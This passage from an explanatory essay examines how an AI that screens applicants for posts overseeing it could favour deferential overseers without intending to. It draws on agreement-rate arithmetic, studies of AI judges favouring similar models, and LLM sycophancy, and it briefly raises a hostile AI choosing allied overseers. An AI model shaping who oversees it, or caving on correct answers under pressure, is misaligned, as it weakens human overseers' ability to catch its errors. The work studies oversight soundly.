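# How an AI screening its own overseers could select for deference without intending to

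## An AI that helps choose the people who oversee it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer is anyone with the authority to correct or stop the system, such as a senior radiologist who audits the findings of a scan-reading program or a compliance officer who can order its retraining.

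Employers now use AI to screen applicants for many kinds of job. If they come to use it for oversight posts, a system could help choose the people who later judge its work. One worry is that a hostile AI would fill these posts with allies. A less obvious worry is that an honest AI trying to choose competent overseers would still fill them with people who rarely contradict it. No known study has examined an AI choosing its own overseers. The evidence comes from hiring, the evaluation of AI models and human institutions, so applying it to overseers requires inference.

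### The arrangement

An imaginary public agency uses a general-purpose AI system to draft decisions on benefit claims. Its human reviewers can reverse a draft or halt the system. The agency has five reviewer posts to fill, and two hundred people apply. The same AI system scores their files against the job description, keeps forty applicants, interviews them and scores their answers. It then combines the scores into a ranking and recommends ten people, with a short assessment of each. A board of human officials reads the assessments, meets all ten and appoints five. The five then review the drafts of the system that screened them.

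The screening AI is the system in this sequence that scores, interviews or shortlists candidates for the job of overseeing it. The board formally appoints the overseers, but the AI has already removed 190 of the 200 applicants, and the board never meets them. If the AI's scores favour a trait, that trait will tend to be more common on the shortlist than among the applicants. However carefully the board chooses among the remaining ten, it cannot appoint the person ranked fortieth. A real organisation might use only part of the sequence, for example by letting the AI score files while people conduct the interviews, which would reduce the AI's influence but not remove it.

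### Deference and independence

Deference means adopting the AI's judgement because it is the AI's, without checking it independently. Independence means forming a judgement without relying on the AI, so that the AI's errors don't become one's own. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft decision, finds it well argued and signs it is deferring. A reviewer who works out the right decision from the claimant's payslips and the rules before opening the draft is independent, even if she ends up signing it.

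An independent reviewer therefore need not disagree often. If the system drafts correctly 95 times in 100, a competent independent reviewer will approve most of its drafts because they are right. A deferential reviewer will approve those drafts too. The difference that matters for safety is in how the two handle the five incorrect drafts, and an observer who doesn't know which five those are will have trouble telling the reviewers apart.

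When the AI is more accurate than the person on some kind of case, and the person has nothing to add, deferring to the AI is the best way to get that case right. But a reviewer who always defers adds no oversight, because every outcome is the same as it would have been without a reviewer. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only where the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe is synergy, in which the person and system together perform better than either would alone, and this requires the person to sometimes see what the system missed.

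A deferential candidate may still look well qualified. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The deferential reviewer at the benefits agency can have full authority to reverse drafts, steady attention and a sincere wish to protect claimants. But everything she knows about the case comes from the draft, and a CV won't show that.

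### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as a signal detection problem. Signal detection is the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from background noise, and here the signal is a faulty output. Each case falls into one of four cells, according to whether the AI was right and whether the overseer objected. The numbers below are for an imaginary reviewer who has checked 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong.

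| | Overseer accepts | Overseer objects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance (912) | False alarm (38) |
| **AI is wrong** | Missed error (15) | Caught error (35) |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer objects to, here 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of the AI's correct judgements that the overseer objects to, here 38 out of 950, or 4 per cent.

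An employer should want a wide gap between the two rates, because neither means much alone. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 drafts has a false-alarm rate of zero but also a catch rate of zero. A reviewer who objects to every fifth draft without reading it will catch about 10 of the 50 errors and raise about 190 false alarms. Both rates are then 20 per cent, and the objections carry no information about which drafts contain errors.

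Even the good reviewer in the table was wrong in 38 of her 73 objections, more than half, because correct drafts outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one. To see that she is good at her job, an observer needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of both the AI and the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the true outcome of many oversight decisions will be difficult or perhaps impossible to identify. An employer without ground truth may instead use the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a candidate's judgement matches the AI's. This rate counts a missed error the same as a correct acceptance.

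### How the bias can arise without intent

An aligned AI sincerely pursues what its principals (the people and organisations it works for) want, which here includes good oversight of itself. It can still make mistakes, and these are enough to start it selecting overseers for deference without intending to.

The bias can come from how the screening AI measures good judgement. Where nobody has supplied the correct answers, the nearest substitute is the AI's own answers, so a candidate who spots a flaw that the AI has missed loses marks for it. This doesn't depend on self-interest, since the same method would mark the candidate down if the post were for overseeing some other system.

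The bias can come from the candidates, who may present themselves differently once they know an AI will assess them. It can also come from feedback, if the agency adjusts its screening based on how earlier appointees turned out and counts those who worked smoothly with the system as successes. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a similar loop in training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so poor oversight can feed back into the systems people are supposed to oversee.

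In each case the AI isn't trying to weaken anyone's oversight, so even conclusive evidence that it is honest doesn't show an investigator whether its scores favour deferential people. The scores can favour them while the AI reports its reasons truthfully.

### Why an employer would use an AI for this

The agency could avoid the problem by leaving selection to human recruiters, but recruiters have weaknesses of their own, and a large field experiment measured some of them. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They received 3,296 applications over about two months from April 2024. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview, or a control group whose members only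 had to confirm their interest. The recorded interviews had five standard questions, with up to two minutes for each answer.

A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters then scored the same recorded interviews, 1,019 of them in the main sample. The tool had access only to transcripts, not to faces, voices or CVs. Its scoring model had learned to judge quality from more than 125,000 earlier interviews rated by human experts. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and applied the same criteria. They did not know that an AI was also scoring the candidates or that they were part of an experiment.

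About a year after the candidates applied, the researchers found roughly 80 per cent of them on LinkedIn. A candidate whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers put both scores into one statistical model, the AI's figure fell slightly to 6.8 points and the recruiters' fell to 0.9, though the difference between the two figures was only weakly significant. Among people who had been unemployed when they applied, only the AI score predicted who found work.

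Avery and colleagues attribute the gap to common human failings. The recruiters' scores for later questions correlated with their score for the first at above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Their scoring also drifted over the working day, and nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale.

The AI's advantage is real but small. Its score accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job, compared with 0.6 per cent for the recruiters' score. Getting hired also doesn't show that someone does the job well. Since many employers use similar software, some of the AI's success may come from other companies' tools scoring the same kinds of answer highly. The evidence is weaker still for oversight posts, because a LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether a reviewer catches errors, and nobody in the experiment was applying to supervise the tool that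 scored them. The results give an agency some reason to let an AI look for employable people, but no reason to think it can find good overseers.

When the recruiters and the AI ranked the same interviews on the same criteria, men made up 62.9 per cent of the recruiters' top quarter and 48.1 per cent of the AI's. Changing the evaluator can therefore change the make-up of a shortlist even when the criteria stay the same. Selection also began before any scoring, because many applicants dropped out. In the control group, 85 per cent confirmed their interest and 68 per cent of those invited to a live interview took part, but only 40 per cent completed a recorded one. Telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, a difference that could be chance, so the recording seems to have put people off more than the AI did.

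### Automation bias and the EU's AI Act

Research on oversight has mostly studied what happens to people after they become overseers. The best-known hazard at that stage is automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier describe as the human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. They note that researchers had documented it in aviation long before the current generation of AI. A reviewer may also defer for other reasons, such as having four minutes per file or a manager who dislikes delays.

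Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's next step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. On that view, five reviewers who were independent when an agency appointed them could be much less so a year later. Selection has its effect earlier, by determining who gets the post. Laux and Ruschemeier report that automation bias has individual causes as well as causes in the organisation and the system's design. If so, applicants presumably differ in how prone they are to it, and a screening process could favour the more prone without anyone noticing.

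The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses automation bias by name in Article 14. That article covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as education, employment and criminal justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the provider of such a system must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

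- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 covers how overseers work and what the system must allow them to do, but it contains no rule on who selects them. For certain biometric identification systems, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match, but it doesn't regulate how they are chosen. A related criticism from Laux and Ruschemeier is that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the company that provides the system, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses it and assigns the staff.

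Article 26 comes closest to regulating how overseers are selected. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The organisations are otherwise free to organise their own resources. The article doesn't mention independence from the system or forbid the system from helping to choose its overseers.

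Another part of the Act may apply to the arrangement indirectly. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, for instance by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment agency's tool that searches profiles and generates a shortlist. An AI that screened applicants for oversight posts would seem to fall into the same category, although this is an interpretation of the text, not an official ruling. The benefits agency would then need human overseers for the screening as well as for the benefit decisions. If it gave that job to its existing reviewers, people the AI had helped select would be overseeing its screening.

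### How things stand in late 2026

AI screening is now an ordinary part of hiring. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of US firms, and 94 to 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, use AI tools somewhere in recruitment. They also cite a report that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies rely on algorithmic screening for some roles. These figures are second-hand, come from sources published between 2021 and 2025, and don't show how much the tools influence final decisions.

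It is unclear whether any AI developer or public body lets a system help choose its own overseers, and the benefits agency example does not represent a documented case. An organisation could start doing this without deciding to. For example, an AI company's personnel department might use the company's own model to sort job applications, including applications for jobs testing or reviewing that model.

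## Judging trust by agreement with the AI

Suppose the benefits agency adds a practical test to its screening. Each applicant reads old claims, each with the AI's draft decision attached, and says whether the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency has never worked out the correct answers, because a specialist would need several hours per file. The screening AI therefore marks the tests by comparing each applicant's answers with its own.

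The same thing can happen without an explicit test. If an AI scores interview transcripts for "sound judgement" or "technical accuracy" and has no answer key, it can only judge a candidate's answers against its own.

### Why disagreement looks like error

This way of marking has a reasonable basis. Suppose the AI correctly estimates that it is right on 95 claims in 100. It assumes that half the applicants are strong (right 90 per cent of the time) and half are weak (right 60 per cent of the time). On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that exactly one party is wrong, so a strong applicant will disagree with the AI on 14 per cent of claims and a weak one on 41 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, one disagreement lowers the probability that an applicant is strong from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, and one agreement raises it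 to about 59 per cent. When the two disagree, the applicant is wrong in about 86 per cent of cases.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro built a model of the news market on this inference. A reader who is unsure of a news source's quality thinks better of it when its reports match what she already expected, and she is reasoning correctly from what she knows. Firms that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers receive independent evidence about what happened, which for the agency would mean an answer key.

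The AI can misjudge applicants badly if it overestimates its own accuracy. Suppose it assumes it is right on 95 per cent of claims but is really right on only 70 per cent. It will still treat disagreement as the applicant's error, even though a strong applicant who disagrees with it will be right about 79 per cent of the time. The test would not reveal this, because applicants are marked against the AI's own answers.

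### "Yes men"

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how the same comparison can affect people who already have a job. In its model, a firm needs a worker to put effort into finding something out but has no objective measure of how well he did, so it compares his report with his supervisor's opinion. This rewards effort, since a worker who hasn't looked into the matter will more often report something far from that opinion. It also gives a worker who has some idea of what the supervisor thinks a reason to report that instead of his own finding.

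In this model, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's attempt to get people to work hard, not from any wish for flattery. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty. Under their integrity contracts, the worker does the work and also reports truthfully. If they are right, comparing a worker's report with the employer's own view produces conformity only when the employer uses the comparison in certain ways. This helps an agency only if someone designs the marking scheme with that problem in mind, which an AI that simply counts matching answers has not done.

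These arguments are theoretical, but an experiment with language models produced something similar. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge model, working without an answer key, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions of that kind. Once the researchers blocked "I don't know" as a reply, it answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly, so the training had not erased its knowledge of the capitals. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss of these answers.

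Training changes a model far more than a job interview changes a person, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't indicate how applicants would behave. The useful finding is that a judge's mistakes can suppress correct answers that the person or model being judged still has, and that the usual summary figures can hide this.

### The agreement rate

An applicant can agree with the AI because she reached the right answer herself, because she made the same mistake, or because she copied. A short formula shows how much each contributes to the agreement rate. For yes-or-no questions it needs three quantities:

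- *a* is the probability that the AI is right
- *h* is the probability that the candidate's own judgement is right
- *d* is the probability that the candidate copies the AI instead of using her own judgement

With probability *d* she copies and is certain to agree. With probability 1 − *d* she judges for herself. She and the AI are then both right with probability *ah* and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so both cases count as agreement:

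agreement rate = *d* + (1 − *d*)[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

To catch an error of the AI's, she must refrain from copying and also be right:

catch rate = (1 − *d*)*h*

The false-alarm rate is (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), since she raises a false alarm when she doesn't copy and is wrong.

All three formulas assume statistical independence. The candidate's own judgement must be as likely to be right on claims the AI gets wrong as on claims it gets right, and she must be equally likely to copy the AI on both. Neither condition will hold exactly in practice.

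The table gives the results for four imaginary candidates when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Candidate | *h* | *d* | Agreement rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.9 | 0 | 86.0% | 90% | 10% |
| Follower | 0.6 | 0.8 | 91.8% | 12% | 8% |
| Independent novice | 0.6 | 0 | 59.0% | 60% | 40% |
| Skilled follower | 0.9 | 0.8 | 97.2% | 18% | 2% |

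The AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims. The expert objects to 45 of them and the follower to 6, but the follower's overall rate of agreement with the AI is almost six percentage points higher. An AI that ranked these two by agreement would recommend the follower, even though the expert gives the right answer on 900 claims and the follower on 880.

Skill does raise agreement with the AI. The expert and the novice both judge entirely for themselves, and the expert scores 27 points higher on agreement. For people who never copy, each extra ten points of accuracy adds nine points of agreement. If applicants never copied, or all copied equally often, ranking by agreement would put the most accurate people first.

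The ranking goes wrong when applicants differ in how much they copy. The expert outscores a candidate with the follower's ability only if that candidate copies less than about 66 per cent of the time. To match the follower without copying, the expert would have to be right on about 96.4 per cent of claims, which would make her more accurate than the AI. Even a person who never made a mistake would score only 95 per cent, because she would object to every AI error. The skilled follower scores higher than that while missing more than four in five of those errors.

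A less accurate AI makes this worse. If it is right on 70 per cent of claims, the expert's agreement rate falls to 66 per cent, while the follower's barely changes, at 90.8 per cent. The penalty for independence is therefore largest when the AI makes the most mistakes and most needs someone to catch them.

The formula also changes what a disagreement means. In the earlier calculation, applicants were either strong or weak, and disagreement pointed to weakness. Suppose instead that half of them resemble the independent expert and half resemble the follower. One disagreement then raises the probability that an applicant is the expert from 50 to 63 per cent. An honest AI could do the arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if it did not allow for applicants who copy.

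### Shared mistakes

People can also make the same mistakes as an AI without copying it. A badly worded rule may mislead both, or the candidate may have learned the job from the same guidance the developer used in training. Suppose the expert is still right on 90 per cent of claims overall but on only half of those the AI gets wrong. Her agreement rate rises from 86 to 90 per cent, while the share of the AI's errors she catches falls from 90 to 50 per cent. Screening by agreement would now rate her higher, even though she is a much weaker check on the AI and has not deferred to it.

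The assumption about copying can be wrong in the candidate's favour, because a sensible reviewer might accept routine drafts and work through the odd ones herself. Suppose the skilled follower in the table did this, still copying 80 per cent of the time overall but only 20 per cent of the time on claims the AI got wrong. She would catch 72 per cent of the errors and agree with the AI 94.8 per cent of the time. She would be an excellent overseer, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that somebody is a poor one. But an AI ranking candidates by agreement would place her below the original skilled follower, who catches 18 per cent of the errors.

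Researchers who compare AI models have a way of separating overlap in mistakes from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It is called error consistency, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take it as their starting point:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the expression in square brackets above, calculated from each party's overall accuracy. Two parties whose mistakes are unrelated score zero, as the independent expert does against the AI. The expert with shared mistakes scores about 0.29, and the follower about 0.48. The score is a much better guide than raw agreement, although it cannot distinguish copying from a shared blind spot. Calculating it also requires knowing both parties' accuracy, so the agency would still need ground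 truth for at least a sample of claims.

### AI judges and models that resemble them

The formula shows what would happen if an AI scored candidates by how much they agreed with it. Only evidence from real AI systems can show whether they do anything like this, and the closest evidence concerns AI models that grade other models.

Goel and colleagues refined error consistency into a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options instead of only its top choice. A score of zero again means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would.

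They then asked the models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version that asked for a written answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice version, which had known answers, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, using their own knowledge instead of an answer key.

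Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to the models that most resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent.

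The figure of 0.84 overstates the bias, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge simply by being right. When the researchers held the accuracy of the judged model constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B, and each of the five smaller judges had a higher correlation than any of the four larger ones.

To find where the marking went wrong, the researchers had a panel of five models grade the same answers using the correct solutions. Most judges had ranked strong and weak models in roughly the right order, but they consistently accepted too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B was good at spotting weak models' mistakes but was more lenient with stronger models, which were also more similar to it. This pattern should worry an agency, because the people near the top of a shortlist are the ones whose mistakes the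 AI is least able to detect.

The result is a correlation. Goel and colleagues say that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that. The judges were open-weight models released in 2024, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and are well behind the systems of late 2026.

Later work supports this, though it isn't an exact replication. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses the agency's marking scheme, with a judge model's own answers serving as the answer key for other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of better ones. If mistakes were unrelated, marking by agreement would slightly understate the accuracy of any candidate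 who is right more than half the time, as it does for the expert (86 per cent instead of 90). The overstated scores therefore mean that judge and candidate were making the same mistakes.

*Play Favorites* (2025) covers commercial models. After controlling for quality, it found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, and some also favoured their own writing. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias. Many of the effects were small, but they could change rankings when all the models scored highly. Sharing a developer is a cruder measure of similarity than sharing mistakes, which may explain why Llama judges showed a bias in the other study but not in this one. No known study has repeated the full similarity analysis with the leading models of 2026.

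Newer models might be better judges because they know more, but more capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy, even among models built by different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models that also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate ones, across providers. An agency that used a second company's AI for the screening might therefore get many of the same blind spots.

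In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller, weaker supervisor models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from its supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). A weaker supervisor can evidently contribute something when it knows things the stronger system doesn't. Marking overseers by their agreement with the AI gives them no credit for such knowledge where the AI's answer is wrong.

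All of this concerns AIs judging other AIs. People probably differ from an AI in more ways than another AI does, and nobody has measured whether, or how strongly, AI judges favour humans whose mistakes resemble their own. Some effect probably remains, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that matches its own, whoever wrote it.

### Human examiners with the same habit

Human recruiters show a related bias, and the best evidence for it comes from a natural experiment in Spain. *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?* (Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga, 2009) studies the entry exams for judges and prosecutors from 2003 to 2007. Candidates first took the same multiple-choice test as everyone else that year. Those who passed took two oral tests before one of 27 committees of nine examiners, the first mostly on civil and criminal law and the second on other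 fields such as procedural and administrative law. A lottery over surnames assigned candidates to committees, so the committees started with comparable candidates.

Committees with more specialists in civil or criminal law marked the first oral test more harshly. An increase of one standard deviation in their expertise lowered grades by 0.25 points out of 25. The candidates they eventually passed had scored slightly higher (0.42 marks, or about 5 per cent of a standard deviation) on the multiple-choice test, which mainly covered the same subjects.

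The paper's explanation is that an examiner can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably in her own field, so it makes sense for her to set a higher bar there and a lower one where she is guessing. People who are strong in her field then pass more often, even if she doesn't like people who resemble her any better than others. By the paper's own account, the data fit another explanation equally well, which is that examiners simply think their own field matters more.

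The effect on who got through is small and uncertain. The estimate stayed the same when the researchers also controlled for the examiners' age, sex and experience, but was no longer statistically significant. The journal version, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012), describes applicants who share the recruiters' strengths as significantly more likely to be hired.

Their explanation, applied to a screening AI, adds a problem that the agreement formula leaves out. Suppose the AI is reliable on benefit law but weak on how self-employed people are paid. It can assess a candidate's knowledge of the law precisely and will apply a high standard, but it can't distinguish a good answer about irregular income from a merely plausible one, so those answers will hardly affect the ranking. The shortlist will be full of people who know the law, which the AI already handles well. A former bookkeeper who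 would have caught its mistakes on self-employment won't rank higher for her expertise, even if she and the AI never disagree during the interview.

### Do AI systems give way to people who contradict them?

A serious objection to this argument is that language models are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. If a screening AI backs down whenever a candidate challenges it, confident dissenters might do well in its interviews, and the bias could favor them over deferential candidates.

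Language models do tend to give way when challenged, at least slightly older ones. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models to decide whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The models were GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic and two from DeepSeek. When the experimenter told a model it was wrong and asked it to reconsider, the models reversed between 15.5 and 34 per cent of their judgements. When the experimenter only asked "Are you sure?", they reversed 4 to 11 per cent. The experimenter challenged right and wrong answers alike, and the models abandoned a correct answer about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

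These figures are not all consistent. With only two possible answers, the reported reversals should have cut accuracy by about 13 points on average, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3 points from the baseline. The models' first answers may have been better in that part of the experiment than in the baseline, but the gap is large for that explanation. Jittham also warns that the results may not hold for newer models.

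Even taken at face value, reversals on this scale wouldn't raise the independent expert's agreement rate above the follower's. If she argued every time the AI marked her wrong, and it reversed its judgement in 34 per cent of cases, the highest rate in the experiment, her effective agreement rate would rise from 86 to about 91 per cent. That is still just below the 91.8 per cent the follower reaches without arguing. The AI would have to reverse more than 41 per cent of its disagreements with the expert before she overtook the follower. It might also reverse its judgement less often on benefit claims it usually gets right than on hotel reviews, where the six models' average accuracy was only about 60 per cent.

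Many screening arrangements give candidates no chance to argue. The commercial tool in Avery and colleagues' hiring experiment scored transcripts after the interviews were over, so candidates couldn't dispute a mark with it. Models may also behave differently when they act as judges. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. Models that stayed fairly neutral when answering the questions tended to take a side when judging other answers. When they judged a debate between two other AI systems, they mostly kept to their initial position regardless of which systems were debating. These questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether such judges would also hold on to a factual mistake. But its results make it risky to predict how a model will mark candidates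 from how it behaves in conversation.

The objection is strongest for a live interview in which the AI states its view and the candidate can reply, because a sycophantic interviewer might favour assertive people. But assertive candidates aren't necessarily independent. In Jittham's experiment, the challenge only claimed that the model was wrong, without giving any evidence, and it often worked. An AI that gives way like this will reward a candidate who objects to sound drafts as readily as one who has found a real error. The agency would then get reviewers with a high false-alarm rate, and some of them might have no better a catch rate than the follower.

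## How candidates adapt to an AI interviewer

In the agreement formula, applicants judge every claim the same way no matter who is assessing them. Real applicants want the job, and many will think about who is assessing them before they answer. They can change what they say, have an AI write their application, or decide not to apply.

### What people tell an AI about themselves

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants, on whether people describe themselves differently when they think an AI will assess them. Under AI assessment, participants presented themselves as somewhat more analytical and less intuitive. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI values analysis over feeling.

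Their pilot used real adverts on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Two adverts described the same event-planning job, but one said that an AI would assess applications and the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). They averaged 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on the platform, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself.

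In Study 1 they did assign people at random to face either an AI or a human. They asked 513 participants to imagine applying to a fictitious college and say how they would approach an unspecified task. Those facing an AI scored 6.00 out of 7 for an analytical approach, against 5.59 for those facing a human, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The AI group scored lower for an intuitive approach (4.20 against 4.82). Four replications produced effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations.

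People adjust to human assessors too, but less. In Study 3, participants who described themselves without expecting an assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those facing a human averaged 5.60 and those facing an AI averaged 5.85, more than twice as far from the baseline. Goergen and colleagues then considered a hypothetical employer that accepted only people scoring above 6. At that threshold, 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Some of that may be ordinary variation, since participants filled in the questionnaire twice, at least four days apart, but similar patterns appeared at other thresholds.

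Most of these answers had no consequences for the people giving them, but in Study 4, 1,789 people competed for places in a selective pool of research participants. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive of themselves. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to a score from 10 to 26, and a lower score means that someone presented themselves as more analytical. The median was 16 for people facing assessment by an algorithm and 18 for those facing assessment by a person. The effect is small, but it shows that people also adjust how they present themselves when something is at stake.

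Studies 5a and 5b used the same ranking task to test whether beliefs about AI caused the change. Participants who first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong had a median score of 20, the same as under a human assessor and two points above the ordinary AI group. When participants wrote down why an algorithm might consider emotion and intuition, the effect reversed, with a median of 21 against 20 under a human and 19 in the ordinary AI group.

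Study 6, the last study, comes closest to the benefits agency, where an AI screens candidates and a human board appoints them. Some participants learned that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median was 19, between the medians for AI alone (18) and a human alone (20). The agency's board would therefore reduce the adjustment but not end it.

The finding that bears most directly on oversight came from additional questions in Study 3. Under AI assessment, participants played down how much ethical and social considerations matter to them and how willing they are to take risks. They also rated themselves lower on creativity and effort. A benefits reviewer needs to notice when a draft that follows the rules would leave a family without money, and she has to risk being wrong when she stops it. If applicants hide these qualities from an AI interviewer,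 it will be worse at finding people who have them. The researchers present this result as exploratory, so it still needs a study designed to test it.

### From self-presentation to deference

None of the twelve studies measured deference. A candidate who stresses her analytical side may even be implying that she would check the AI's work more carefully. Several other assumptions must hold for these results to imply that AI screening would select deferential overseers.

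Applicants would have to believe that a screening AI favours people who agree with it before they had a reason to act deferentially. They may believe this, but someone applying to be a reviewer could just as easily assume that the employer wants a critic. An advert asking for independent minds might not change how they answer, because in Study 4 the shift towards analytical answers did not depend on what participants thought the position required.

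Candidates would also have to act on that belief by softening their objections. Some applicants already do something similar. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) collected 18,285 Reddit posts and comments about recorded AI interviews and spoke to 17 people who had taken them. Nine of the 17 said they deliberately used certain keywords. One had filtered his answers because he felt the system couldn't handle nuance, and another avoided surprises because it couldn't ask follow-up questions. A good reviewer's objections often depend on some unusual detail of a case, which such applicants would leave out. The evidence shows that these tactics exist but not how common they are, since the interviewees came through US universities and several of the Reddit forums exist to trade interview advice.

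Candidates' softened answers would lead the AI to select for deference only if it rewarded them, as it would if it scored answers by how closely they matched its own views. If it failed to detect the softening, it would have less information about its applicants but would not be selecting for deference.

Finally, behaviour in the interview would have to predict behaviour at work to some degree. An applicant who hides her doubts in the interview may voice them freely once she is hired. These studies do not show whether people who adapt more to an AI assessor also defer more to an AI they supervise.

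Some evidence points the other way. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used less deceptive self-presentation in recorded interviews than in live ones, perhaps because no interviewer was present to impress. A human panel might therefore hear more flattery than an AI does, though it would be aimed at the panel and not at the system the successful candidate will oversee.

### The cost of changing an answer

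Even if the interview had no effect on how anyone later behaved, it could change who got the job, because some people find it easier than others to tailor their answers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem mathematically. Its opening example is a school that finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, and so considers the number of books in admissions. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

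In their model a "Jury" publishes a rule *f* for accepting or rejecting people. A "Contestant" with true features *x* can then present different features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The Contestant chooses *y* to maximise

payoff = *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

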